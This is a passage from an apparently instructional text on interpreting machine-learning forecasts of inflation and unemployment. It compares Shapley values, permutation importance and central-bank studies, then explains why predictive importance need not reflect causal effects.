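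The average forecast in the earlier eight-quarter example is 3%. When expected inflation and the oil price change are both high, the tree forecasts 6%. Knowing only that expectations are high gives an average forecast of 4.5%, and knowing only that oil is high gives 4%. If we add expectations first, they raise the forecast by 1.5 points, from 3% to 4.5%. If we add them second, they raise it by 2 points, from 4% to 6%. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.75 points. Oil adds 1 point if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its value is 1.25. The two values sum to 3 points, the gap between the tree's 6% forecast and the 3% average.

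| Expectations | Oil | Forecast (%) | Shapley value, expectations | Shapley value, oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| low | high | 2 | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| high | low | 3 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| high | high | 6 | +1.75 | +1.25 |

Unlike the other scores, these can be positive or negative. In the third row, the forecast equals the average because the effects of high expectations and low oil prices cancel out. The method also divides an interaction equally between the two predictors. When both are high, the forecast is 0.5 points above what their separate effects would give, so each receives 0.25 points. Split-based importance gave the whole interaction to whichever predictor the tree split on second.

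To rank predictors over a whole period, forecasters usually average the absolute Shapley values. That gives 1.5 for expectations and 1.0 for oil, or 60% and 40%. Split-based importance gave 64% and 36% in the tree that split on expectations first, and permutation importance gave 5 and 2.5, or 67% and 33%. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but the proportions differ.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computing, because 60 predictors can be combined into more than a billion billion sets. Software therefore samples some of the sets or uses a shortcut for trees called Tree SHAP. Averaging over the missing predictors can create impossible combinations of values, just as shuffling can. Some versions of Tree SHAP account for the relations between predictors, which reduces this problem.

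### Two scores for the same unemployment forecasts

Marcus Buckmann and Andreas Joseph compared Shapley values with permutation importance in a 2022 Bank of England working paper, which appeared in a journal as *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting* (2023). They forecast the change in the US unemployment rate over the next twelve months, using its latest change and nine other predictors chosen for their economic meaning. They tested the models on the 359 months from January 1990 to November 2019, retraining them every twelve months on earlier data.

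Industrial production ranked first by Shapley values averaged over four machine learning models, followed by share prices, consumption and past unemployment. Consumer prices, the money supply and the oil price ranked near the bottom. Permutation importance gave a different ranking. In the random forest, for example, the interest rate on three-month US government debt looked more important by permutation than by Shapley values.

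Permutation importance measures a predictor's effect on accuracy, while a Shapley value measures its effect on the forecast, whether the forecast is right or wrong. To find out why the two rankings differed, Buckmann and Joseph shuffled each predictor again, but recorded how far the forecasts moved instead of how much the error rose. The new ranking was closer to the Shapley ranking. In the eight-quarter example the two agree exactly, since shuffling moves the forecast by an average of 1.5 points for expectations and 1.0 for oil.

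They also calculated ordinary permutation importance on out-of-bag data, where the training and test months come from the same period, and the rankings agreed closely. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the relations between unemployment and its predictors changed between the training and test periods. A gap between the two scores on later data can therefore be a warning that a model has learned patterns that no longer hold.

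Shapley shares also differed between models. Ridge regression often gave quite different shares from the machine learning models. Gradient boosting, which builds small trees one after another to correct the errors so far, put more weight on past unemployment than the other models did. But the shape of each relation was very similar across the machine learning models. In all of them, a large fall in share prices went with a large rise in unemployment a year later, while a large rise in share prices went with only a small fall in unemployment. Ridge regression missed this difference because it can only fit a straight line.

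The training period mattered particularly for ridge regression. When they trained it on data up to 2000 or 2008, past unemployment had no predictive power. After the financial crisis, past unemployment gained a positive effect, which Buckmann and Joseph attribute to the long stretch of rising unemployment. The relation that gradient boosting found kept much the same shape throughout but became larger.

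### Testing the contributions against what happened

A large Shapley value shows that a predictor moved the forecasts, but it could have moved them in the wrong direction. Joseph's *Shapley regression* tests for this by regressing the actual outcomes on the predictors' Shapley values:

$$y_t = \phi_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

If the model has learned a predictor's contribution correctly, the predictor's coefficient $\beta_k$ is 1. The contributions should have been larger if the coefficient is above 1, and smaller if it is between 0 and 1. The test checks whether a coefficient of zero or less can be rejected. Only a positive coefficient counts as support, because the Shapley value already includes the sign of the effect.

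The table shows the results for gradient boosting, the most accurate model over the full test period. Each predictor's share is its portion of the total size of the Shapley values.

| Predictor | Share of Shapley values | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 21.7% | 1.13 | 0.000 |
| Share prices | 19.1% | 0.94 | 0.000 |
| Consumption | 17.7% | 1.10 | 0.000 |
| Past unemployment | 17.5% | 1.44 | 0.000 |
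| Business loans | 6.6% | 3.09 | 0.000 |
| Three-month interest rate | 6.2% | 4.27 | 0.000 |
| Personal income | 4.0% | −0.39 | 0.682 |
| Oil price | 3.5% | 0.30 | 0.387 |
| Consumer prices | 2.1% | 0.27 | 0.438 |
| Money supply | 1.6% | −8.47 | 1.000 |

The model relied on the four leading predictors about as much as it should have. The interest rate's contributions had the right sign but would have fit the outcomes best if they had been about four times as large. The money supply's contributions were small and had the wrong sign. An importance chart would show both the interest rate and personal income as fairly minor predictors, but only the interest rate passes the test.

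Predictors with larger shares tended to pass, although the method does not guarantee this. A predictor can have a large share and still fit poorly. In the ridge regression, personal income had the fourth-largest share, 13.8%, but a coefficient of −0.66.

The 359 test months contain only about thirty separate years of data, because the twelve-month changes overlap, as Kohlscheen's three-month changes did. P-values that treated the months as independent would be too small. The result applies only to the period tested. Buckmann and Joseph say that the shares do not measure the effect of a one-unit change in a predictor unless the model is linear. They describe the relations their models learned as "not causal" but possibly worth investigating with structural models.

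### More predictors, less agreement

Buckmann and Joseph repeated the exercise with 97 predictors instead of ten. The forest's average error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55 percentage points, but the ranking became harder to use because the ten highest-scoring predictors accounted for only 41% of the total score, and it took 39 to reach 80%.

The models also agreed less, which is another case of the Rashomon effect. The Shapley shares of the neural network and the support vector regression had a correlation of 0.93, but the forest's shares had correlations of only about 0.7 with theirs. The shapes of the relations had matched closely with ten predictors, but they no longer did.

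Condensing the 97 series into two summary factors gave the forest its smallest average error, 0.52 points. Those factors mix series from most parts of the economy, so an importance score for either one would be hard to interpret. The working paper recommends a short list of predictors chosen by experts as the best compromise between accuracy and interpretation. A short list makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking then covers fewer variables, as in Kohlscheen's study.

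Each predictor's share was similar across ten versions of the gradient boosting model that started from different random numbers, but the Shapley values for individual months could differ substantially. An explanation of why a model forecast higher unemployment in a particular month is therefore less reliable than a ranking of predictors over thirty years, unless the forecaster averages several versions.

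### Central-bank forests for the euro area and France

Central banks care about the range of possible inflation rates as well as the most likely one. A *quantile regression forest* estimates this range by keeping all the past outcomes in each final group instead of only their average. In *Density forecasts of inflation*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes used one with 500 trees and 60 monthly series to forecast euro-area inflation three to twelve months ahead. They tested it on 2002 to 2022, adding three months of data at a time.

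For forecasts six months ahead, the series were ranked by the average size of their Shapley values. The three-month Euribor, an interest rate at which banks lend to one another, came first for both headline and core inflation. Building permits, firms' plans for their selling prices and the unemployment rate followed for headline inflation. For core inflation, the ten-year government bond yield came second and consumers' expectations of prices third.

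In the 2024 version of the paper for Insee, the French statistical institute, the top seven series made up only 39% of the total. Most of the forecast therefore came from series outside the published ranking.

The researchers also added up the Shapley values within groups of series for 2019 to 2022. This works because a forecast's Shapley values always sum to its difference from the average forecast. Inflation expectations and producer prices contributed most to the forecasts of rising inflation, while financial variables, including the Euribor, contributed little. Euro-area interest rates were close to their lower limit until 2022, which may be why they were of little use in predicting the rise.

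Commodity prices also contributed little, in years when energy prices rose sharply. Lenza and colleagues suggest that other series, such as inflation expectations, already reflected the effect of commodity prices. The group labels can be misleading, since two of the seven series under "inflation expectations" are US consumer price indices, which measure past inflation in another country. The researchers say they only want to know which variables provide the signal and do not explain what causes the forecasts to change.

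For France, the 2024 paper used a different set of variables to forecast consumer prices one month ahead. Its Shapley values cover July 2021 to November 2023.

| Forecast | Period | What the Shapley values rank | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, headline, 6 months ahead | 2002–2022 | Single series | Euribor, building permits, firms' selling-price plans |
| Euro area, core, 6 months ahead | 2002–2022 | Single series | Euribor, ten-year bond yield, consumers' price expectations |
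| Euro area, headline and core, 6 months ahead | 2019–2022 | Groups | Inflation expectations, producer prices |
| France, headline, 1 month ahead | July 2021–November 2023 | Groups | Commodity prices, financial variables, economic activity |

Commodity prices were among the largest contributors in France and negligible in the euro area, though the two periods overlap by a year and a half. This difference does not show that commodity prices matter more to French inflation, because the horizons differ and the French model uses different series. Lenza and colleagues say that the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. Within the euro-area study, the model and the horizon stay the same, so the different results for 2019–2022 come from the change of period and from grouping the series.

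### When the forecasts are poor

We can learn little about inflation from a ranking if the model forecasts poorly, and a model can become inaccurate after training. Suppose we use the tree from the eight-quarter example in a later period, when the predictors take the same values as before but inflation is 3% in every quarter. The tree still forecasts 1%, 2%, 3% and 6%, so its MSE is 3.5, while a constant forecast of 3% would be exactly right.

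| Score | Expectations | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Split-based, from the original training data | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Average size of Shapley values, later period | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Permutation importance, later period | 0 | 0 |

The split-based scores and the Shapley values do not change, because they are calculated without the later outcomes. Permutation importance falls to zero on average, because shuffling replaces bad forecasts with equally bad ones. A Shapley regression would also make the problem visible, because its coefficients would be zero.

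The French forest forecast poorly but still gave a detailed ranking. Its RMSE one month ahead was 1.67, about seven times the 0.24 of Insee's own forecasts. Insee's forecasters had an advantage because they worked in the middle of the month being forecast and had early figures on energy and food prices. But the forest also reacted slowly when inflation rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it missed the fall that began in May 2023. The contribution of commodity prices stayed large until the end of the period. Lenza and colleagues interpret this as imported inflation and say that the breakdown agrees with the view of Insee's forecasters. The lasting contribution may equally show that the forest kept responding to commodity prices after their effect had faded.

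In the euro area, the forest's accuracy depended on the forecast horizon. The table compares the forest's RMSE for headline inflation with those of a random walk and the official projections of the ECB and the euro area's national central banks.

| Months ahead | Forest | Random walk | Official projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
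| 12 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.65 |

The published ranking is for six months ahead, where the forest beat the random walk by 17% and matched the official projections. At twelve months it did worse than the random walk, so a ranking for that horizon would describe a model less accurate than repeating the latest figure. Lenza and colleagues also compared the forest with a combination of 500 linear models. The forest was less accurate around the 2008 financial crisis but adapted faster to the low inflation of the following decade. They recommend it as an addition to linear models, not a replacement.

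Other comparisons are also mixed. The later replication of Medeiros and colleagues produced poor US forecasts for 2020–2022, and Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter (2025) forecast Dutch inflation best with ridge regression. In Goulet Coulombe's forecasts of average US inflation over the next two years, even the least accurate version of his Macroeconomic Random Forest had an RMSE 27% below that of a regression on past inflation, compared with 16% for the best other method. For quarterly inflation, an ordinary forest was slightly better, provided he first condensed the lags of each series into a few weighted averages.

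Buckmann and Joseph's forest had an average error of 0.58 percentage points when forecasting unemployment twelve months ahead, compared with 0.61 for a simple regression on the latest change in unemployment. At three years ahead the gap was much larger, 0.61 against 0.80, and the forest was the most accurate of the models they compared. Their importance rankings are for the twelve-month forecasts, where the forest used ten predictors and hundreds of trees but its error was only about 4% lower than the regression's.

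## Why a useful predictor need not be a cause

Calculating an importance score requires only recorded values of the predictors and the outcome. In a large sample, both split-based and permutation importance depend on the algorithm's settings and the *joint distribution* of the data, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. A causal effect, however, depends on what happens to the outcome after someone sets a predictor to a chosen value. Pearl writes the outcome's distribution in that case as $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. The ordinary $P(Y \mid X = x)$ describes the outcome in cases where the predictor happened to equal $x$.

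Different causal systems can produce identical data. Suppose a predictor $x$ and inflation $y$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. At least three causal systems fit this description.

| System | Permutation importance of $x$ | Effect on $y$ of raising $x$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ affects $y$: $y = 0.5x$ + noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $y$ affects $x$: $x = 0.5y$ + noise | 0.5 | 0 |
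| A hidden cause $c$ affects both: $x = 0.71c$ + noise, $y = 0.71c$ + noise | 0.5 | 0 |

In all three systems the best forecast of $y$ is $0.5x$, and shuffling $x$ raises the MSE by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Any other calculation on the $x$ and $y$ columns would give the same answer for all three. More data would not distinguish them, so an analyst who wants the causal effect needs information from outside the dataset.

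A teacher can use students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied, but adding points to a grade does not change those hours. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) uses this example to distinguish a regression from an equation that still holds when someone intervenes.

### A common cause

A supply shock is a sudden change in the cost or availability of goods, such as the closure of a major port. Let $c$ be a supply shock with variance 1, and let inflation be $2c$ plus noise. Forecasters read about the shock and adjust their forecasts, so let expected inflation be $e = c$. Expectations have no effect on inflation in this system.

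If the dataset has a column for expectations but none for the shock, a good forest learns to forecast $2e$. Shuffling the expectations column replaces $e$ with another month's value $e'$, which adds an error of $2(e - e')$. The variance of this error is 4 + 4 = 8, so expectations have a permutation importance of 8. If a central bank persuaded forecasters to expect one point less inflation, actual inflation would still be $2c$ plus noise.

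The same data could also come from a system in which expectations matter. Suppose

$$\pi = (2 - b)\,c + b\,e + \text{noise}$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $b$ is the causal effect of expectations. Since $e$ always equals $c$, this reduces to $2c$ plus noise for every value of $b$. Expectations score 8 whether their effect is 0, 1 or 2. The score is therefore no evidence against an effect either.

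Recording the shock helps only if expectations sometimes move separately from it. Suppose expectations again have no effect, but forecasters make errors with variance 0.25, so that $e = c$ + error. If the data omit the shock, the best forecast is $1.6e$ and expectations score 6.4. If the data include it, the best forecast is $2c$ and expectations score 0. If expectations had an effect of 1, they would score 2.5 even with the shock in the data, so the scores could now distinguish the two systems.

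Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten systems, including one with hidden common causes. In that system, six predictors were noisy readings of six unrecorded causes of the outcome, and twelve more were unrelated random numbers. None of the eighteen affected the outcome, but the first six were relevant by every predictive definition. The researchers mostly scored predictors with the true forecasting rule instead of an estimated one, so errors in fitting a model do not explain the gap between predictive relevance and causal effect.

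### A policy that offsets what it responds to

Central banks raise interest rates when they expect high demand to push prices up. Let inflation be demand minus the interest rate, plus noise:

$$\pi = d - r + \text{noise}$$

Here $d$ is demand, with variance 1, and both variables are measured as deviations from their averages. Raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by one point. The bank sets the rate at $r = kd$, where $k$ is how strongly it responds to demand.

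If $k = 1$, the rate offsets demand completely, so inflation is pure noise, unrelated to the rate in the data, and the rate's importance is 0. Milton Friedman compared a successful central bank to a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler runs more on cold days and the indoor temperature barely changes, so someone who studied only the records could conclude that the boiler does not heat the house.

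If $k = 0.5$, the rate is half of demand, and inflation is $d - 0.5d = 0.5d$ plus noise, which equals the rate plus noise. A model given only the rate therefore learns a slope of +1. High rates go with high inflation because both follow strong demand. The table shows the result for other values of $k$.

| Bank's response $k$ | Slope the model learns | Permutation importance of the rate | True effect of the rate |
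|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3 | 1.125 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | +0.33 | 0.125 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | 0.125 | −1 |

The interest rate loses importance as the central bank gets better at stabilising inflation. The slope in the data has the right sign only when the bank overreacts, and even then it is far too small.

Zhao and Hastie give a similar medical example from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model predicted deaths among patients with pneumonia and learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the better treatment lowered their death rate. The pattern was accurate for patients treated under that policy, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have harmed the patients most at risk.

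### A chain of causes

Higher oil prices can raise consumer prices by raising the prices that factories charge. Suppose the oil price change $o$ has variance 1, producer prices $p$ equal $o$ plus separate influences with variance 0.5, and inflation equals $p$ plus noise. Oil then affects inflation only through producer prices, and a one-point rise in oil raises inflation by one point.

| Measure for oil | Oil is the only predictor | Producer prices are also in the data |
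|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit importance | 1 | 0 |
| Error reduction, averaged over orders of adding the predictors | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of oil on inflation | 1 | 1 |

When the data include producer prices, the best forecast uses only those, so shuffling oil prices does not change it. A real forest would usually still give oil a small positive score, like the noisy copy in the earlier example. Kohlscheen's six predictors included both oil and global producer prices, so oil's score probably leaves out some of its effect on inflation.

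The third row shows Shapley's averaging applied to the error reduction. Oil lowers the MSE by 1 if the model adds it first and by 0 if second, so its average is 0.5. Raskutti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with two chains of three variables. A score of this kind was positive for the earlier variables in each chain, while a variant that takes the smallest contribution over all subsets was zero for them. The earlier variables affect the outcome, but they add nothing to a forecast that already uses the last one.

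The averaged score is not a causal measure, though, because oil would get the same 0.5 in a system where it has no effect on inflation. Suppose producer prices, with a variance of 1.5, affect both inflation and oil, perhaps because busy factories buy more oil. If $o = \tfrac{2}{3}p$ plus noise with variance 1/3, and all the variables are normal, the data have exactly the same distribution as in the chain.

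### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues define five kinds of irrelevance. The table applies them to expectations when the data omit the shock, to the interest rate when it fully offsets demand and is the only predictor, and to oil when the data include producer prices. The entries are for a model that makes the best possible forecast.

| Meaning of "$x$ is irrelevant" | Expectations | Interest rate | Oil |
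|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: changing $x$ does not change the model's forecast | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal: $x$ by itself contains no information about the outcome | relevant | irrelevant | relevant |
| Conditional: $x$ adds no information to the other predictors | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based: the best forecast without $x$ is as accurate as the best forecast with it | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
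| Causal: setting $x$ to another value does not change the distribution of the outcome | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |

In all three cases, the causal definition gives the opposite answer to the functional, conditional and risk-based definitions. Drop-and-refit importance corresponds to the risk-based definition. Raskutti and colleagues list the target of split-based importance as "unclear", because when predictors are redundant, the score depends on how the algorithm chooses between them.

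They also prove that the marginal and causal meanings agree under three conditions:

1. *Randomisation*: the value of $x$ is unrelated to what the outcome would be at any given value of $x$, as when a researcher assigns $x$ by lottery.
2. *Consistency*: when $x$ happens to take a value, the outcome is the same as it would be if someone had set $x$ to that value.
3. *Positivity*: the lottery can produce every value of $x$ that the researcher asks about.

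Consistency means that the outcomes observed at $X = x$ are the outcomes that setting $X$ to $x$ would produce for those cases. Randomisation makes those cases representative of all cases. So $P(Y \mid X = x)$ equals $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, and either both change with $x$ or neither does.

If the central bank in the second case set its rate by lottery, with variance 1, demand would no longer be related to the rate. A model with the rate as its only predictor would learn the correct slope of −1, and the rate would score 2. But randomising a variable does not always make its importance score reflect its causal effect. If a lottery set the oil price, oil would still score 0 in a model with producer prices, because the theorem concerns only the relation between oil and inflation.

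Economists can rarely run such lotteries on national economies. The statistician Udny Yule wrote in 1897 that the study of economic causes offers "many opportunities for fallacious conclusions", partly because statisticians can seldom experiment. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues quote the passage in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, a presentation on explaining machine learning models.

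### Granger causality

Economists also use the word "cause" in a predictive sense. In 1969 the econometrician Clive Granger proposed that one series causes a second if its past values improve forecasts of the second that already use all other available information, including the second's own past. Economists now say that the first series *Granger-causes* the second.

This is close to asking whether a predictor has positive drop-and-refit importance in a model that already includes past inflation. Economists usually test for it with linear regressions, while a forest can also find nonlinear relations. Permutation importance is a less reliable guide, as the earlier example of expected inflation and wage growth showed.

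Granger's definition requires the cause to come first, which rules out some cases of reversed causation but not anticipation or common causes. Suppose a port closes in January, forecasters raise their expectations in February, and shop prices rise in June. Expectations Granger-cause inflation if the data do not include the closure. An interest rate that fully offsets inflationary pressure does not Granger-cause inflation, although it is the reason inflation is stable. Oil prices do not Granger-cause inflation either, once producer prices contain all the information in oil prices that helps forecast it.

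Granger's ideal was to use all the information in the universe, so that no common cause could be missing. In practice, researchers use the variables in their dataset, which may leave out a common cause.

### When the policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, a point economists call the *Lucas critique*. People and firms base their decisions partly on how they expect the government to act, so a new policy changes their behaviour, which changes the relations in the data.

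In the interest-rate example, the bank offsets half of demand, so the model learns that inflation equals the rate. If demand is 2 points above normal, the rate and inflation are both 1 point above normal. Now suppose the bank mistakes the slope of +1 for a causal effect and responds half as strongly to demand, hoping to lower inflation. The rate falls to 0.5, and the model forecasts inflation of 0.5, but actual inflation rises to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

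In that example the rate's true effect stays at −1, so an analyst who knew it could have predicted the result. Lucas's point is that a change in policy can also change the true equation, because firms that expect a weaker response from the bank may raise prices more for the same level of demand. A ranking of predictors calculated under the old policy doesn't contain that information, and neither does an equation that leaves out how people form expectations.

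In their Bank of England paper, Buckmann and Joseph note that recessions and financial crises, like policy changes, can break relations that held before. They call machine learning models "non-structural" when the models show correlations without strong assumptions about how the data arose. A structural model includes such assumptions, for example about how firms set prices, and Buckmann and Joseph recommend examining them when comparing the two kinds of model.

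### The economists' warnings

Kleinberg and colleagues explain why a method that forecasts well may misstate the role of each variable. Suppose a regression estimates one coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. A forecaster would do well to shrink the second coefficient, perhaps to zero, because such an uncertain estimate adds noise to every forecast. But the variable could still have a large effect that the data are too noisy to show. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned for forecasts offer few useful guarantees about coefficients unless the analyst adds many other assumptions.

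The same paper shows how to keep a forecasting question separate from a causal one. It predicts which elderly Americans would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, because surgery with a long and painful recovery is of little use to someone about to die. It leaves out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. This makes the task closer to a pure forecast of how long each patient would live.

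Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, write that machine learning "solves a different problem" from the one economists usually study. It aims to predict an outcome, while much economic research aims to estimate a parameter, such as the effect of schooling on wages. They add that easy-to-use software increases the risk that people will misinterpret the output.

Athey and Imbens observe that machine learning researchers are usually not interested in how much the expected outcome changes with each predictor, which is what the coefficients of a linear model measure. They also say that people often read too much into which variables a penalised regression selects. They compare a tree's choice of variables to *omitted variable bias*, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a related variable and attributes its effect to one that remains.

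Researchers have adapted random forests to estimate causal effects, including how an effect differs from one person to another. One version uses part of the data to choose each tree's splits and another part to estimate the averages in its final groups. Researchers using these methods still need a reason to think that treated and untreated cases are comparable. The adapted forests also estimate something different from ordinary forecasting forests, so their results do not justify a causal reading of the importance scores from a forecasting forest.

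### When a forecasting model can show causes

Zhao and Hastie reply that a forecasting model can sometimes support a causal conclusion. They start from the partial dependence plot, which shows the average forecast at each value of one predictor. Its formula is the same as one that Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observed data, the *back-door adjustment*:

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \int E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, dP(z)$$

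The left side is the average outcome if someone sets $X$ to $x$. The right side averages the expected outcome at $x$ over the other variables $Z$, weighting each value of $Z$ by how often it occurs. A good forecasting model estimates the expression inside the integral, and the plot averages these estimates.

The equation holds only if the other variables meet Pearl's *back-door criterion*, which has two parts:

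- $X$ does not affect any variable in $Z$, directly or indirectly.
- $Z$ blocks every back-door path between $X$ and $Y$. A back-door path is a series of causal links that joins the two and begins with something that affects $X$. Roughly, each such path represents a common cause.

Zhao and Hastie distinguish three notions of importance: a predictor's influence on the model's forecast, its contribution to accuracy, and its causal effect. They place split-based and permutation importance under accuracy. To interpret a model causally, they require an accurate model, enough knowledge of the subject to judge the back-door criterion, and a tool such as the partial dependence plot. Importance scores are not among these requirements.

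Zhao and Hastie try the method on Boston house prices, with air pollution as the possible cause. They assume that pollution does not affect the other variables, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms, and that those variables block all the back-door paths. The curves suggest that pollution made little difference to prices until it reached a high level, where prices fell sharply. They say further research is needed to find out whether the fall is causal or reflects some other difference between districts.

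Distance from the city's job centres shows why the first part of the criterion matters. In the raw data, houses farther out cost more. But the model's forecasts fall with distance when the other columns stay fixed, which suggests people will pay more to live near work if the neighbourhoods are otherwise alike. Location may affect crime and other features of a district, so holding them fixed may remove part of its effect. The total effect of distance and its direct effect have opposite signs.

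Oil has the same problem in the chain example. Its partial dependence plot would be flat, because producer prices stay fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that such plots show *natural direct effects* on a model's forecast, which are the effects when every other predictor keeps its value from before the intervention. The paper proposes a different plot for the total effect, in which the other predictors respond according to a causal model. For oil, that plot would rise by one point for each one-point increase in oil. The analyst has to supply the causal model, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that it can be hard to identify in real applications.

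### Could inflation data meet the conditions?

The table applies the back-door criterion to three predictors from the published rankings. Its entries are plausible judgements based on economic reasoning, the kind of knowledge Zhao and Hastie's second requirement calls for.

| Predictor | Other predictors it may affect | Common causes missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation, 20 economies | The exchange rate | Announced tax changes, wage agreements, interest rates |
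| Oil price, 20 economies | Global producer prices, expected inflation | Changes in world demand not reflected in the other columns |
| Interest rate, United States | Later values of bond yields, housing starts and employment | The central bank's own forecasts |

Expected inflation comes closest to meeting the first part of the criterion, because expectations mostly respond to the other variables in Kohlscheen's list. It does badly on the second part because the banks surveyed know about next year's tax rises and recent wage agreements, which affect inflation but are missing from the data. If a government announces a higher sales tax, expected inflation rises and then actual inflation rises, even if expectations have no effect on inflation.

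Expectations also raise a problem with consistency, because nobody can set them directly to 3%. A central bank might change them with a speech, or a government with a tax announcement, and the two could affect prices differently. Anyone asking about the causal effect of expectations therefore has to specify how they would be changed.

The US data contain many more possible common causes, but more columns can also make a causal reading worse. Suppose oil and demand are unrelated and each has variance 1. The central bank sets its rate to $r = o + d$, and inflation is

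$$\pi = d + o - 0.5r + \text{noise}$$

A one-point rise in oil directly raises inflation by 1. It also leads the bank to raise the rate by 1, which lowers inflation by 0.5, so oil's total effect is 0.5. A model that sees only oil learns the right slope of 0.5. If we add the interest rate $r$ but have no data on demand, the model can forecast inflation as $0.5r$ without using oil. Among months with the same rate, those with higher oil prices had weaker demand, and the two effects on inflation cancel out. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as the rate here, a *collider*. Including it in a model can create a misleading relation between its causes.

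Medeiros and colleagues use 508 columns, which include lags of each series. An interest rate from three months ago can affect this month's housing starts, so the older rate fails the first part of the criterion. The latest month's rate might pass if it is reasonable to assume that rates take a month to affect the other series, but the central bank also acts on forecasts and discussions that the database does not record.

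The requirement for an accurate model is also hard to meet. Kohlscheen's forest explained about half of the variance of inflation in held-out rows, and the US forest was not much better than ridge regression, which relied on different variables. Even an accurate model provides little information about interventions unlike anything in its training data. If the bank has always raised its rate in step with demand, the data contain no months of high demand and low rates, so any forecast for such a month is an extrapolation.

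Kohlscheen's curve for expected inflation also does not follow the back-door formula exactly, because he held the other five predictors at their averages instead of averaging over their observed values. The two methods agree if the predictors' effects add up, but they can differ when predictors interact. His slope of 1.1 describes the forest's forecasts, and reading it as a causal effect would require all the assumptions above. Economists have other ways to estimate the effects of expectations, oil and interest rates, such as studying changes that were unrelated to the state of the economy.

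Zhao and Hastie see their plots as a source of causal hypotheses that researchers can test with randomised experiments or carefully designed observational studies. They stress that the plots should not replace such studies.

### Sign and size

Some researchers have built causal assumptions into the importance score. Gao and Zhao, in *Counterfactual Explanability of Black-Box Prediction Models*, extend measures such as the Sobol index from shares of variance to outcomes under different interventions. When predictors affect one another, their method uses a diagram of the causal links. Causal Shapley values, which measure each predictor's contribution to a forecast, are similarly calculated by setting predictors through intervention. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a predictor with a causal Shapley value of zero may still affect the forecast, because positive and negative contributions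 can cancel out.

An ordinary permutation score would leave out important information even if every condition for a causal reading held. Suppose a lottery sets a predictor $x$, and each one-point rise in $x$ changes inflation by $\beta$ points. For a perfect model, the permutation importance is

$$PI = 2\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Squaring removes the sign of the effect, and multiplying by the variance makes the score depend on both the size of the effect and how much the predictor varied. Very different effects can therefore have the same score.

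| Effect of a one-point rise | Standard deviation of the predictor | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |
| +0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| +2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The same causal effect could also produce very different scores in two countries. If a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by one point in both, and the rate has a standard deviation of 2 in one country and 0.5 in the other, the scores are 8 and 0.5.

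A partial dependence plot can show the sign and size of an effect when the conditions for a causal interpretation hold, but it may hide an effect that changes direction. Suppose a predictor raises inflation when the economy is strong and lowers it by the same amount when the economy is weak, and the two situations are equally common. The plot is flat, while the permutation importance is positive. A policymaker would need to know the effect in the current state of the economy and how many months it takes to appear, and permutation importance measures neither of these.

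## Studies that try to measure the causes of inflation

To measure a causal effect, economists look for changes in a variable that the rest of the economy didn't cause. They call an unexpected change of this kind a *shock*. Examples include a war that cuts oil production and an interest rate decision that surprises investors. Structural studies isolate shocks by making assumptions about how the economy works, and some researchers run experiments to create their own variation. We can compare their results with the forest rankings one driver of inflation at a time, but the results and rankings often measure different things.

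### Oil shocks in 55 countries

Oil prices can rise because a war cuts supply or because the world economy is booming. Ha, Kose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Drivers of Inflation*, separate the two cases by looking at what else moved at the same time. They used quarterly data from 1970 to 2022 for 55 countries, 29 of them advanced economies. For each country they estimated a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations that forecasts each variable from recent values of all of them. The variables were global output, global inflation and the oil price, plus the country's own inflation, output, interest rate and exchange rate.

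The forecast errors are the movements that the past does not explain, and the researchers treat them as mixtures of seven underlying shocks. Many different mixtures fit the data equally well. Ha and colleagues kept only those in which each shock moves the variables in the directions that economic theory predicts, a method called *sign restrictions*. These are their rules for the three global shocks over the first two quarters:

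| Shock | Global output | Oil price | Global inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger global demand | up | up | up |
| Oil price shock | down | up | up |
| Better global supply | up | up | down |

When oil prices and inflation rise unexpectedly, the method attributes most of the movement to an oil price shock if output falls and to demand if output rises. The researchers also assume that a country's domestic shocks do not affect the global variables in the same quarter, which is more plausible for a small country than for the United States. They make no assumption about how a global shock affects a country's own inflation.

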